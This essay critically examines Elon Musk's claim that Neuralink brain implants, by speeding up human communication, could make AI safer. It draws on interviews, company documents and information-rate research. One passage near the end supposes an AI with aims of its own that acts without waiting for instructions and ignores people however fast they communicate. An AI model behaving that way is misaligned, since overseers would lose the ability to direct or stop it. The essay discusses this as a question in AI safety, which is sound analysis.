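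News reporters mostly treated the essay as a statement by Musk. The text accompanying Fortune's video debate of 24 April, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2017), calls it his "recent interview with Wait But Why". In the video, the editor Andrew Nusca says the company "sounds like the most Elon Musk thing to ever Elon Musk". Treating the essay as Musk's statement was reasonable, given how little critical distance Urban kept from him. But Musk's claims reached the public with a long, cheerful explanation and without the questions a reporter might have asked.

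MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* was the toughest of the early responses. Its reviewer complained that Musk never revealed how he would get from the crude devices of 2017 to the wizard hat, leaving only "a dotted line" between them, and dismissed his timeline as "pure malarkey". Most of the neuroscientists and entrepreneurs the reviewer approached declined to comment because there were no technical details. Andrew Schwartz of the University of Pittsburgh, who had connected paralysed people to robotic arms, said he did not know what Musk was up to. Several others thought Musk's money and nerve might be just what the field needed.

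The reviewer conceded that some symbiosis between brains and computers already existed. When a paralysed person types with an implant, the computer can finish the word, and a robotic arm can work out the details of a movement once the user indicates a goal. A future implant might similarly complete thoughts without the wearer noticing. This picture of merging is much more concrete than Urban's, and it makes the problem with the identity claim easier to see, because someone has to decide which completions the software offers.

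Hill found the essay "bloated, self-indulgent, and too cute by half" and thought Urban was "besotted" with Musk. He counted 321 words on the dangers of brain interfaces, less than 1 per cent of the essay, followed by a section on why the technology would be a good thing anyway. Urban says far more about the dangers of AI, but he presents them as the reason for building the interface. Hill also objected that Urban had not told readers about his relationship with Musk. He decided that Neuralink was both a defence against AI and a surrender to it, since Musk still considered AI a threat and had concluded that people would have to join it.

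Some of Hill's criticism was unfair. He wrote that the essay arrived nearly eight weeks after the announcement, but it took just over three, and the stick figures don't weaken its argument. He was right that mainstream commentators had barely engaged with the essay, and he guessed that few of them had the patience to read it. The coverage that did appear was mostly about whether Musk could build the device and how soon, and hardly anyone asked whether it would make AI safer.

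Hill also noticed that Urban's wizard hat looks just like the one Mickey Mouse wears in *Fantasia*. In that story, an apprentice borrows his master's magic to avoid his chores, then cannot stop the broomsticks he enchanted.

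## 2018 to 2022: symbiosis and medicine in interviews and product events

After Urban's essay, Musk seldom spent more than a minute or two on the AI argument. He made it in interviews and at Neuralink events, usually alongside promises about paralysis, blindness or memory loss. Six occasions between 2018 and 2022 give a fair idea of how much it still mattered to him.

### Six occasions

In September 2018 Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan he worried less about AI than he used to, mostly because he had become fatalistic. He had spent years asking people, including Congress and a meeting of all 50 state governors, to slow AI down and regulate it, and "nobody listened", according to the automatic transcript in Sonix's *Joe Rogan Experience #1169*. He thought the most likely danger at first was people using AI as a weapon against each other. When Rogan asked whether people would merge with the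 technology or give way to it, Musk said merging was probably the best scenario and was Neuralink's long-term purpose. Rogan then asked what he was trying to accomplish, and Musk described the AI layer without mentioning patients.

Two years earlier, Musk had told Altman that a fast link would solve the control problem. Now he said of AI that "we will not control it", but a few minutes later he said that if billions of people merged with it, the outcome would be "the sum of human will". These claims seem to conflict, since people whose wills decide the outcome are presumably in control of it. He may have meant that people would lose control unless they merged with AI.

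That November, on the television programme *Axios on HBO*, he called symbiosis Neuralink's long-term aspiration. He wanted a "democratization of intelligence", so that governments and large corporations would not have a monopoly on it, and he thought this was probably about a decade away. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, he also described a nearer-term use. Electrodes in the motor cortex would send signals past the severed part of a patient's spine to small controllers near the muscles. He hoped to treat memory loss as well, and said how sad it was for a mother to forget her children.

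Neuralink first showed its technology publicly on 16 July 2019, in a San Francisco planetarium. Musk began with symbiosis, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s Latest Startup Wants to Test Brain-Reading Sensors in Paralyzed Patients*. He said the company would treat serious diseases, but that its final purpose was "to secure humanity's future as a civilization relative to AI" (Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI*). His staff talked more about medicine. The head surgeon, Matthew MacDougall, said he had been "humbled by how helpless we are treating neurological diseases" (Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk-backed Neuralink unveils brain-implant technology*). Inverse reported that the first trial would be for people paralysed by injuries high in the neck, and that Musk hoped to start it before the end of 2020.

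In November 2019 the podcaster Lex Fridman offered Musk three ways to escape harm from AI: safety research, settling other planets, and merging with it. Musk answered that AI safety lacked investment and that the government should have an agency to oversee AI, as it does for drugs and aircraft. He did not choose merging, and he connected Neuralink to AI risk only later, when Fridman asked what excited him about the company. Musk said it would first treat brain diseases and injuries, and that those treatments would be "steps to address the existential risk associated with digital superintelligence".

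Fridman asked whether Musk hoped Neuralink would let people merge with AI. According to the machine transcript in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Elon Musk*, Musk put the chance "above zero percent" and joked that the odds might improve from one in a million to one in ten as the company made progress. These figures are not serious estimates. He also wanted the interface to arrive "before the singularity, or at least not long after it". The singularity is the point at which superintelligence makes the future impossible to predict. Allowing the interface to arrive later is therefore a large concession, because nobody can know whether people will still be able to get implants by then.

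In July 2020 Musk tweeted, "If you can't beat em, join em", and called this Neuralink's mission statement, The Independent reported. But his prepared talk at the company's next event, on 28 August, did not mention AI. According to the volunteer transcript of Musk (2020), *Neuralink broadcast*, he said the goal was to "solve important brain and spine problems", and that almost everyone who lives long enough will have one. He then introduced three pigs: Gertrude, who had an implant; Joyce, who had never had one; and Dorothy, who seemed healthy after having hers removed.

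AI came up at the end, when a moderator asked everyone on stage what they most wanted the device to do. Aviv (2022), in *The Neural Link*, gives the answers of thirteen employees. They wanted to restore sight, end pain, understand consciousness, send thoughts without words, revisit old memories and climb rocks without fear. None of them mentioned a danger from AI. Musk did, and said that a good symbiosis with it "might be the most important thing that a device like this achieves". (Aviv moved two passages from earlier in the event into this part, so the order may not be exact.)

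Musk returned to opening with AI at the "Show and Tell" of 30 November 2022. He complained that phones limit people to the speed of their thumbs, and Engadget's *Neuralink CEO Elon Musk expects human trials within six months* quotes him calling this the fundamental limitation to address. *What I saw in the Neuralink Show and Tell Video* (Palmer, 2022), one viewer's notes, lists a short-term goal of treating disorders of the brain and nervous system and a long-term goal of "Alignment with artificial general intelligence" (AI that can do most of what people can).

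| Occasion | Where AI came up | How Musk put it | Medical aims beside it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Rogan, September 2018 | Rogan's questions about AI and merging | "if you can't beat it, join it" | None when he explained Neuralink's purpose | Sonix |
| Axios on HBO, November 2018 | Main topic | "achieve a symbiosis with artificial intelligence" | Spinal cord injury, memory loss | Axios |
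| Launch, July 2019 | Opening | "even in a benign A.I. scenario we will be left behind" | Paralysis first, then other brain disorders | Inverse |
| Lex Fridman, November 2019 | Fridman's question, then Musk's answer on Neuralink's benefits | "if you cannot beat them, join them" | Memory loss, stroke, spinal cord injury, schizophrenia | Lex Fridman Podcast |
| Pig demonstration, August 2020 | Closing answers | "the combined will of the people of Earth" | Paralysis, blindness, depression, seizures and others | Aviv |
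| Show and Tell, November 2022 | Opening | "mitigate the long-term risk of artificial intelligence" | Sight and movement | Engadget |

Musk brought up AI in all six appearances. From Axios on HBO onwards, he said much the same thing each time, that medical uses would come first but that AI mattered most.

### What Neuralink put in writing

On the night of the 2019 launch, Neuralink also circulated a technical paper, which a medical journal published that October. Musk (2019), *An Integrated Brain-Machine Interface Platform With Thousands of Channels*, has Musk as its only named author. It describes flexible threads carrying electrodes, a robot that sews them into the brain, and tests in rats. The largest version had 3,072 electrodes, compared with no more than 256 in the earlier human experiments it cites. The paper presents the system as both a research platform for rodents and a prototype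 for clinical implants. The implants are meant to let patients with spinal cord injuries control a mouse and keyboard, and perhaps one day move again. The paper does not mention AI risk, symbiosis or healthy users.

That alone proves little, because scientists don't usually put their founder's view of civilisation into a paper about electrodes. The paper does show how far the engineering had got. An AI layer would have to send signals into the brain as well as read them. Neuralink had designed its chip to stimulate the brain through every channel, but had "not demonstrated these capabilities" in the paper. By the Show and Tell, Palmer reports, engineers had trained a monkey to look towards flashes on a screen, and when they stimulated the right cells, it looked towards a flash that wasn't there. This is progress towards a visual prosthesis for blind people, but a flash of light is much simpler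 than an AI's opinion, which is the sort of thing Urban had imagined appearing in people's heads.

Neuralink's descriptions of itself changed, but the AI argument is hard to find in any of them. In 2017 the company promised "ultra-high bandwith [sic] brain-machine interfaces to connect humans and computers" on its website, with no mention of illness or AI in that line (Fortune, 2017). A later recruiting profile on Wellfound repeated the line with the spelling corrected and added the goal of letting people with paralysis operate computers and phones. The profile lists total funding of $363 million, so it probably dates from after the July 2021 investment round. In a job advertisement reposted elsewhere, the company wrote of helping people with paralysis now and of inventing technologies to "expand our abilities, our community, and our world".

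After human trials began, Neuralink's mission statement settled into two parts. In Barrow Neurological Institute's *PRIME Study Site Announcement*, the company's near-term aim is to restore autonomy to people with unmet medical needs, and its long-term aim is to "unlock human potential". Neuralink's home page had almost the same sentence in November 2025, with "today" and "tomorrow" in place of the near and long term. The page did not mention that Musk considered AI the main reason for the company.

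The phrase "create a well-aligned future" comes closest to an exception. *An Examination of Prospective Uses and Future Directions of Neuralink*, a 2021 medical review, lists it as the third of three company aims, after treating brain disorders and enhancing the brain. It seems to come from the 2019 launch, where Musk used it when talking about the threat from AI, according to Dezeen's *Elon Musk's Neuralink implant will "merge" humans with AI*. The later mission statements instead use "human potential", which could mean symbiosis with AI but could equally mean infrared vision or playing music in one's head.

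### Why the company wrote one thing and Musk said another

Regulation explains much of the difference. Kenneth Shepard, a BCI researcher at Columbia University, told Axios after the launch that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves an implant only if its benefits far outweigh its risks, and that surgery carries a lot of risk. A treatment for paralysis or blindness might meet that standard, but a faster connection to a phone probably would not for someone who can already use one by hand. Even a treatment can take many years to reach approval. In 2017, MIT Technology Review gave the example of NeuroPace, which started work on an implant to stop epileptic seizures in 1997 and got it approved in 2013, for patients whose condition often leads to brain surgery anyway. In 2022, Fortune still described it as unclear whether regulators would allow implants in able-bodied people.

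This better explains why the company included medicine than why it left out AI. The company was willing to print "human potential," which isn't a medical aim either.

Musk was not especially careful around the FDA. In July 2020 the agency gave the implant "breakthrough" status, which means quicker responses but not approval. Musk left AI out of his prepared talk the next month, possibly out of tact. But he opened his November 2022 talk with AI, even though he still needed the FDA's permission for a human trial that he hoped to start in about six months.

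Patients have reason to care more about the near term than about the company's plans for superintelligence. When deciding whether to let a robot sew threads into their brain, they need to know whether they will be able to use a computer afterwards. Gulf News' *Elon Musk unveils brain computer implanted in pigs* (2020) pointed out that they are also the most likely to accept the risk of an early implant, because they stand to gain the most from it. Neuralink's home page invites people with quadriplegia to join a registry for its trial.

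Musk talked about AI at all three company events, which were mainly for recruiting, so it is harder to argue that recruits needed to hear only about medicine. He evidently thought the subject would attract engineers, or at least not put them off.

A more mundane explanation is that people other than Musk wrote the company's texts. Whoever drafts a mission statement looks for words that most of the staff can accept, and the employees on stage in 2020 wanted many different things, none of which was protection from AI. This is only a guess about who wrote the texts, but it fits Hanson's recollection that each co-founder had wanted something different.

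There is little sign that Musk changed his mind about Neuralink's purpose. Neurotech Reports (2022), a trade publication, welcomed his decision to focus on neuroprosthetics, but also wrote that his ultimate goal of reducing AI risk "seemed to ring true". Musk did promise less over time, going from a solution in 2016 to the best available scenario in 2018 and a chance above zero in 2019.

The gap between speech and documents is therefore weak evidence that Musk was insincere, but better evidence that reducing AI risk was not a working goal at the company. If it had been, one would expect someone to have written down what the AI layer would consist of and what would keep it acting in the wearer's interest, even as a list of open problems. By September 2020 Neuralink had published only one scientific paper since the launch, according to CleanTechnica's *Our Future Will Be Controlled By “Combined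 Will Of The People”* (2020). That paper was about electrode threads implanted in rats.

### "Not a mandatory thing"

At the 2019 launch, Musk said that symbiosis with AI was "not a mandatory thing" and that people could choose it. In the same answer he said that people would be left behind even if AI turned out to be benign. The Economist's *Elon Musk wants to link brains directly to machines* reported him as meaning that this was certain to happen without symbiosis. If so, people could decline an implant only by accepting that they would be left behind, so Musk's case for the device undercuts his assurance that they would be free to choose.

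Musk has a reasonable answer: offering people protection from a danger does not make him responsible for it. If AI is going to leave people behind anyway, an implant gives them an option they would otherwise lack. This answer is weaker if the pressure to get an implant comes from other people who have them rather than from AI, because Neuralink would have helped create that pressure.

This could happen without anyone being forced. Suppose an implant gives its owner an advantage at work worth 10 over anyone without one, and the surgery, risk and upkeep are a burden of 4. The first person to get one gains 6. Once everyone else has one, a person who refuses is 10 behind, while a person who gives in takes on the burden of 4 to draw level, so nearly everyone gives in. They all end up 4 worse off than before, because their advantages over one another cancel out.

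Everyone is better off if the implant also gives each owner a benefit worth more than 4 that doesn't depend on beating other people, such as a better memory in old age. Musk thinks the benefit is the survival of humanity, which would easily be worth more than that. But someone who doubts that merging with AI would make it any safer faces the same pressure from colleagues without expecting any protection.

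The philosopher Peter Singer and Agata Sagan defended individual choice in a 2017 Project Syndicate article. They quoted Kevin Warwick, who had put an implant in his own arm to connect his nervous system with his wife's and said of other enthusiasts, "It's their call." Singer and Sagan agreed, as long as people know the risks and freely consent. They argued that a society that lets people smoke, or climb K2 in winter, has little reason to stop them from volunteering for science. They added that if Musk was right, the volunteers might save everyone.

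This argument is convincing for pioneers, even though the risks are serious. Singer and Sagan mention Phil Kennedy, a researcher who travelled to Belize to find a surgeon willing to put electrodes in his healthy brain. MIT Technology Review reported, without naming him, that he suffered life-threatening complications. But Singer and Sagan do not discuss what happens to people who decline. Climbing K2 doesn't harm the people who stay home, whereas if most of a profession has implants, those who refuse may be worse off because of what their colleagues chose. As more people get implants, it therefore becomes harder for the rest to consent freely.

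#### Who could afford one

Musk told Rogan that the implant was for "anyone who wants" one and that earning power would not matter, because people would earn so much more afterwards. At the launch he joked that a customer could repay a loan for the implant with superhuman intelligence. This might work for early customers, since a surgeon who thinks ten times faster than other surgeons can charge more. Once all surgeons have implants, the extra income shrinks, but they still have to repay their loans. The plan also depends on people still having something to sell, and Musk had worried in Dubai that AI would leave them with nothing useful to do.

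The usual reply is that new technology gets cheaper and spreads, as phones did. CleanTechnica reported that Musk expected the device to be "quite expensive" at first but eventually to cost a few thousand dollars, about as much as laser eye surgery. He told Fridman that the operation could never reach large numbers of people if neurosurgeons had to do it by hand, so Neuralink was building a robot. If each robot did ten operations a day, 300 days a year, reaching a billion people in ten years would take about 33,000 robots, a large number but not an absurd one for a car manufacturer.

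The price is a bigger obstacle to reaching the "billions" Musk had in mind. For someone living on 3 dollars a day, 3,000 dollars is nearly three years' income. Advertising helped phones and websites reach many poorer users by funding the services on them, but Hodak said at the launch that the implant's software could not be ad-supported. That was surely the right decision, but someone other than advertisers will have to pay.

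How much the delay matters depends on whether early advantages compound. People who bought phones late lost little, because they got better phones for less money. Implants could follow the same pattern, and later customers might even be better off, since they would not need a second operation to upgrade. But if the first customers use their extra ability to earn more, buy more computing power and set the rules for everyone else, a ten-year wait could have permanent effects. The wait is more worrying if AI improves very quickly, as Musk expected.

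Falling prices also help only the people who want an implant and can't afford it. They make things harder for those who don't want one. Nobody has to own a smartphone, but it was much easier to live without one when few people had them, and employers and banks did not yet assume that everybody did. If Neuralink succeeded in making implants cheap and universal, it would have answered the complaint about access and strengthened the one about choice. (Some people would have no choice at any price, because their health rules out brain surgery.)

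#### Changing one's mind

Musk used Dorothy the pig to show that the implant could be safely removed. He said that people who no longer wanted it, or wanted a newer one, could have it taken out and still be healthy and happy. Safe removal would be a real advantage for any patient, but Dorothy's implant only recorded signals. Musk told Fridman that after a merger with AI "the vast majority of our intelligence will be digital". Someone who had lived like that for twenty years could presumably still have the electrodes taken out, but they would lose most of their mind, so the option of removal would become less useful the longer a person used the device.

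Musk's political hopes would put people who refuse the implant at a further disadvantage. He wanted billions of people to merge with AI so that their combined will would decide the future. Citizens of a democracy can vote without owning a phone, but in Musk's version people would influence the future through their link to AI. He did not explain on any of these occasions how someone who turned down the surgery would be counted.

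## August 2024: the bandwidth argument in the Lex Fridman interview

By the summer of 2024, two people had a Neuralink implant. On 2 August, Lex Fridman released an interview of more than eight hours with Musk, three Neuralink employees and Noland Arbaugh, a paralysed man who was the first recipient. Musk had complained for years that typing with thumbs is a slow way to communicate with computers. In this interview, he explained at more length why a faster link between brains and computers should make AI safer.

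When Fridman asked whether Neuralink was the best current approach to AI safety, Musk called it "an idea that may help" and said he would not claim it was a panacea (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*).

### Talking to a tree

Musk started by saying that a person communicates at an average of less than one bit per second over a whole day, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces that many tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process). An AI might communicate at terabits (trillions of bits) per second. He said that even in the most benign scenario, the AI would "get bored waiting for you to spit out a few words", and that it would be "like talking to a tree".

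Later in the interview, Musk connected bandwidth to AI alignment. He said he had asked himself many years earlier what would prevent AI from aligning with collective human will, and concluded it was people's low data rate, especially their slow output. He compared the problem to wanting to make a plant happy when the plant is "not saying a lot". He thought an implant could raise human output by three orders of magnitude, maybe six or more, and that this would better align AI with what people collectively want.

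Musk's estimate of the daily average is about right, though partly by luck, because it mistakenly treats a token as one bit. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that each letter of ordinary English carries about one bit of new information, since a reader can guess much of what comes next. A five-letter word therefore carries about five bits. Someone who speaks 15,000 words in a day produces 75,000 bits, or 0.87 bits per second averaged over 24 hours. If a word carries ten bits, the average is 1.7.

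One bit per second for a whole day comes to 86,400 bits, or about 11 kilobytes, which is roughly 1,800 words of plain text. A person who manages 10 bits per second is 10¹¹ times slower than an AI at one terabit per second, and would need about 3,200 years to send what the AI sends in a second. At a megabit (a million bits) per second, the person would be 100,000 times faster than before but still 10⁶ times slower than the AI, and would need eleven and a half days to send the same amount.

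Musk himself forecast that Neuralink would reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and "maybe" a megabit in five years. He hedged this with an "I don't know", so it is best to treat it as a guess. Arbaugh's record at the time was 8.5 bits per second, so the rate would have to double about every three and a half months to reach a megabit by August 2029. By October 2026 the company's record was 11.32, a pace closer to one doubling every five years.

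The daily average is also the wrong number for his argument because it includes sleep and silence. Someone who can type at 10 bits per second could send 576,000 bits in 16 waking hours. The person who speaks 15,000 words a day uses about 13 per cent of that. For most of the day people are listening, working or eating, or have nothing to tell a computer, and a faster link would go unused then, as their keyboards do now.

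### How researchers count the bits

Psychologists began to measure human performance in bits per second soon after Shannon published his theory. In 1952, Hick timed people choosing among different numbers of options. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* recounts that reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of options, so going from four options to eight added the same delay as going from two to four. Each doubling adds one bit to the choice, which means people were processing information at a constant rate.

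Fitts then did the same for movement, expressing the difficulty of reaching a target in bits and dividing it by the time the movement took. In the usual formula, a target of width *W* at distance *D* has a difficulty of log₂(2*D*/*W*) bits. A target 2 centimetres wide and 16 centimetres away has a difficulty of log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so someone who reaches it in half a second has a rate of 8 bits per second.

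Neuralink's figures come from a game called Webgrid, which Bliss Chapman, one of the company's software engineers, explained later in the same episode. Chapman credits the task to Krishna Shenoy of Stanford. The screen shows a grid, one square turns blue, and the player moves the cursor there and clicks. The score is

bits per second = log₂ *N* × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) ÷ seconds,

where *N* is the number of squares. (Some researchers use *N* − 1, to allow for a delete key.) A grid of 35 by 35 has 1,225 squares, so each correct click is worth 10.26 bits. Chapman holds the record among Neuralink's staff, about 100 correct clicks in a minute with an ordinary mouse, which gives 17 bits per second. (Chapman's preparations include sitting on the floor after midnight and eating a lot of peanut butter.) The median employee scores 10. Before Neuralink, the best anyone had done with a brain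 implant was between 4.2 and 4.6. Arbaugh's 8.5 is equivalent to one correct click every 1.2 seconds on that grid.

That is a real achievement, and the formula is a sensible way to track progress in cursor control. It is a much less useful guide to how fast a person can tell an AI what they want. In Webgrid, the computer picks the target and the player has no message of their own to send, so the score measures how well the software recovers an intention that is known in advance.

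The number of bits a click conveys also depends on the grid. Each click conveys 10.26 bits because the blue square could have been any of 1,225 squares. In ordinary use, there might be only eight buttons a person could plausibly want, so a click would convey 3 bits at most. Chapman acknowledged that the design of the task matters, and that some people might score better with 10,000 targets on the screen.

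A wrong click can do more harm in everyday use than in Webgrid, where it cancels one correct click. In a messaging app, it might send a half-written text. The Webgrid score also doesn't reflect the month or so that Chapman's team spent on scrolling alone, because Arbaugh wanted to read manga and small errors in the signal made the whole page shake.

The game also limits the bit rate. A megabit per second would take about 97,500 correct clicks every second, but a screen that refreshes 120 times a second can show at most 120 new targets in that time. That limits even a perfect player to about 1,230 bits per second. Chapman guessed that people could reach between 20 and 40 bits per second, given how long they take to see a target and react to it.

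Musk forecast a megabit per second, and a few hours later in the same episode Chapman, one of his engineers, guessed at a limit of 40 bits per second. Chapman was talking about Webgrid, while Musk was talking about communication in general. But Webgrid is what Neuralink measures, and Musk did not describe any other task on which a person could reach the higher figure.

Chapman's remarks about electrodes support the same conclusion. Adding recording channels improves control roughly logarithmically, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Suppose a thousand channels give 10 bits per second and each doubling adds one more, a step size invented for illustration. A million channels would then give about 20. Extra channels have other benefits, such as a wider range of commands and a steadier signal, but they probably would not increase what a person can express a hundred-thousandfold.

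### What implants had reached by late 2026

Some Neuralink participants have since outscored most mouse users. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) puts the usual range for able-bodied people at 8 to 10 bits per second and reports that several participants had exceeded it by January 2026. One of them, Nick, went above 10 in his first week. The Russian news site SecurityLab (2026) reports that the record of 11.32 followed in the autumn, after Neuralink trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of participants' brain recordings.

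That training also improved stability, which probably matters more than another bit per second to a person who can't use their hands. A decoder, the software that turns brain activity into commands, gradually loses accuracy because the signals from individual neurons drift. The new model looks for patterns that persist over thousands of hours, and some participants now need about ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten minutes a day.

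Laboratories' records are hard to compare because their tasks and scoring methods differ. Even scores for an ordinary mouse vary. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports that mouse users scored 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second on pointing tests, well below Neuralink's range for the same device. (The Brainfingers, a headband that needs no surgery, stayed below 0.5.) Neuralink's participants may well beat most people at Webgrid, but that doesn't mean their connection to a computer is faster in every respect.

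Paradromics, a competitor in Texas, reports that its Connexus implant exceeded 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, and 100 bits per second with a delay of 11 milliseconds. The company describes this as 10 to 20 times the rates in Neuralink's trials. But its benchmark measures how much information the device collects, while Neuralink's measures what a person gets done with the device. A good microphone similarly records a voice at about 700,000 bits per second, which is far more information than the speaker conveys.

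Paradromics has a better point about delay. A decoder can gain accuracy by collecting more brain activity before producing output, and a viewer of an edited video can't tell how long the user waited. Two implants can therefore reach similar words per minute even though one is far more pleasant to talk through.

For people who can't speak, speech decoders are the most impressive of these devices. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, who used his implant every day for two years without researchers present and held a full-time job. In September 2026, Paradromics announced that its first participant had spoken with her grandchildren on a live phone call. She chose her own words instead of copying sentences as in earlier tests, which makes the call a better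 test of communication than selecting squares on a grid.

Speech decoders look slow when measured in bits, though. A Stanford team led by Francis Willett reached 62 words per minute in 2023, which is about 5 bits per second at five letters a word and one bit a letter. That is less than half of Neuralink's cursor record, but anyone who wanted to talk to their family would surely still prefer the speech decoder.

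### Is the channel the bottleneck?

Musk's argument depends on people having much more to say than their bodies allow them to communicate. This is clearly true for some people. Musk gave the example of Stephen Hawking, who thought far faster than his equipment could speak for him and might have been able to keep up with a normal conversation through an implant. The claim is harder to support for healthy people, who can already type with both thumbs.

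In December 2024, four months after the interview, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech published a survey of human information rates, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They collected figures for typing, speaking, memorising digits, solving Rubik's cubes and other activities, and nearly all were around 10 bits per second. A fast typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second, and each character carries about one bit.

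Zheng and Meister counted only differences in action that change the result. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, gives the example of typing, where pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key a little harder does not. The rate measures how fast people choose between possible outcomes. If people can't choose any faster than this, a faster connection to a computer will not help them much. Zheng and Meister suggested, half in jest, that someone typing through a Neuralink with a huge number of channels might communicate about as fast as they would on the phone.

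Their figures for perception and memory weaken Musk's case more than their figure for typing does. Slow fingers might limit typing speed, but people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded first memorise the scrambled cube without using their hands. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so specifying one takes about 65 bits. An expert who memorises an arrangement in five and a half seconds takes in about 12 bits per second.

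Speech gives a higher figure. In 2019 Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages and found that they all convey around 39 bits per second, because languages with faster syllables carry less information in each one. Much of the gap between 39 and 10 comes from how information is measured. Coupé's team measured how hard it is to predict a syllable from the one before, but a listener who follows the whole conversation can predict much better, so each syllable carries less information. At one bit per letter, speaking 150 words a minute conveys 12.5 bits per second. Both estimates for speech are above Neuralink's record, so a healthy person can beat it by talking to their computer.

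#### The case for a hidden surplus

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski disputed Zheng and Meister's figure in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. They argued that the brain works at more than 10 bits per second and that the estimate leaves out the fast, mostly unconscious control of the body. For example, a waiter carrying a full tray across a crowded room continuously corrects his balance but makes very few decisions that an observer would count.

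This is a fair criticism of the number as a description of the whole brain, but it gives Musk's argument little support, because real-time data on how people's ankles adjust would do little to help an AI learn what they want.

Jiang concedes that all the measurements come from people using natural bodies and ordinary tools, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the head that nobody has yet tapped. There are everyday signs of something like it. A witness can recognise a face immediately and then spend an hour failing to describe it to a police artist. An implant that could transmit the remembered face would save a great deal of time, and perhaps the same is true of melodies or the layout of a room. How much of this there is is an open question.

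Jiang doubts that it would amount to orders of magnitude, though, because not all brain activity counts as something a person has said. A speech decoder has to separate the words its user means to say from words they are only reading, imagining or holding back. An implant with more electrodes picks up more of all of these. It might also detect an emotion before the person has decided whether to express it. Somebody has to choose which signals are messages, and if the user does this, it takes time.

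An implant could reach a megabit per second in two ways. People might express a million bits each second, though nothing in the evidence suggests they can. Or the machine might read a million bits each second from their brains, which is much more plausible. But a person who can make choices at 10 bits per second would have chosen at most one in every 100,000 bits the implant sent. The AI would receive a great deal of information about them, some of it useful, but they would have chosen to share very little of it.

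Musk himself gave reasons why slow output is not all bad. He said that having to compress their ideas into a few words forces people to work out what matters most. He expected them to become "far more verbose" with more bandwidth, and compared this to phone apps, which take up several megabytes just to display "Hello world". He also said a meme conveys a lot with very little, because the audience already knows the idea and needs only the new part.

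That last remark applies to AI too. The more a listener can already guess, the fewer bits a message needs. A stranger needs a page of instructions to book someone's holiday, while a spouse may need only "same as last year, but in June". As AI gets better at predicting what people mean, it will need fewer bits from them to do what they ask, so their slow typing will be less of an obstacle.

#### The eyes as a test case

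Musk worried more about output than input, and people do take in vastly more information through their senses than they put out. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* describes Zheng and Meister's estimate for the eye. Each cone, a light-sensitive cell used for colour and detail, transmits about 270 bits per second, and an eye has about 6 million cones, for a total of about 1.6 billion bits per second. A person copying a text on a keyboard extracts from this the 10 bits per second needed to hit the right keys.

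Nick Bostrom had already used the eye to argue against brain implants in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that the retina sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and that the visual cortex has evolved to interpret this signal. The figure is lower than the one for the cones because the retina compresses the signal first. He argued that healthy people can therefore get most of the benefits of an implant from a screen, without the risk of bleeding or infection.

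Bostrom also thought that extra data would do little to speed up thinking or learning unless everything that interprets the data, which is most of the brain, improved too. An upgrade on that scale would amount to building an artificial general intelligence, and there would then be little reason to implant it in a person.

He was equally sceptical about sending thoughts directly. Two computers can exchange files because they store them in the same format, but every brain develops its own way of representing complicated ideas. Sending an idea from one brain to another, or to a machine, therefore requires translating it into symbols that the receiver can interpret, which people already do with language.

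Everyday experience suggests the same thing. Sighted people have had several megabits of visual data per second flowing into their brains since birth, and they still take years to learn calculus.

### "Directionally correct"

In 2017, Tim Urban had asked Musk whether even a whole-brain interface would be enough, since a computer would still think vastly faster than the person attached to it. According to Wait But Why, Musk agreed that it would not solve every problem, but said that raising bandwidth by orders of magnitude "would make it better" and was "directionally correct". He asked, "why would you go in any direction other than this?"

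Musk replied about the speed of communication, though Urban had asked about the speed of thought. Suppose someone spends a minute deciding what to ask an AI and 20 seconds typing it. A perfect link would save only the 20 seconds, letting the person make a third more requests. Once the typing time is gone, it makes no difference whether the link carries a thousand bits per second or a trillion.

A third more is still better than nothing, and Musk never claimed to Urban that the link would close the gap. But the plan requires brain surgery on billions of people, so the size of the benefit matters as well as its direction. "Directionally correct" would be reason enough to want an implant if it were as cheap and safe as a new keyboard.

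There are also approaches that don't depend on faster communication between people and computers. Engineers can make AI better at explaining itself, so that people need less time to understand it. Governments can require developers to slow down, which Musk had requested for years. Laboratories can work on the AI's aims, which would help even if people typed no faster than they do now. Musk's question is a good one to ask someone who proposes doing nothing, but few people who worried about AI were proposing that.

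### Would an AI obey people who said more?

In Musk's example, the person looking at the plant would "really like to make that plant happy" and only lacks information. More data from people would likewise help an AI that already wanted to serve them, but a brain-computer link cannot give an AI that desire.

People's treatment of actual plants does not suggest that communication is what matters. Gardeners keep orchids alive by studying them, without needing any communication from the orchids. Farmers know what weeds need to thrive, and they use that knowledge to get rid of them.

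Existing computers also give reason to doubt that a fast machine will stop responding to a slow person. Musk told Fridman that a phone spends "an eternity" waiting between keystrokes, since it could carry out a trillion instructions in a second. The gap in speed is already about as large as Musk feared, but phones still carry out each command because they have no aims of their own to pursue in the meantime. An AI with such aims might well act without waiting for instructions, and it could ignore them even if a person gave them faster.

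Faster communication could still help people supervise an AI that does listen, but telling it to stop takes only one bit, which a button can send. People need more time to understand the AI's plan well enough to know whether to press the button, and faster output does not speed up the reading and thinking this requires.

Musk spoke of collective human will, for which a shortage of data is even less likely to be the problem. If 8 billion people each sent 10 bits per second, an AI would receive 80 billion bits per second, or about 0.08 terabits. But people want incompatible things, and more detail about each person's wishes would not settle whose should prevail. In a referendum, for example, each voter sends one bit, and the losing side rarely objects that this is too little information.

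## 2025 and 2026: Neuralink's place in Musk's answer to AI risk

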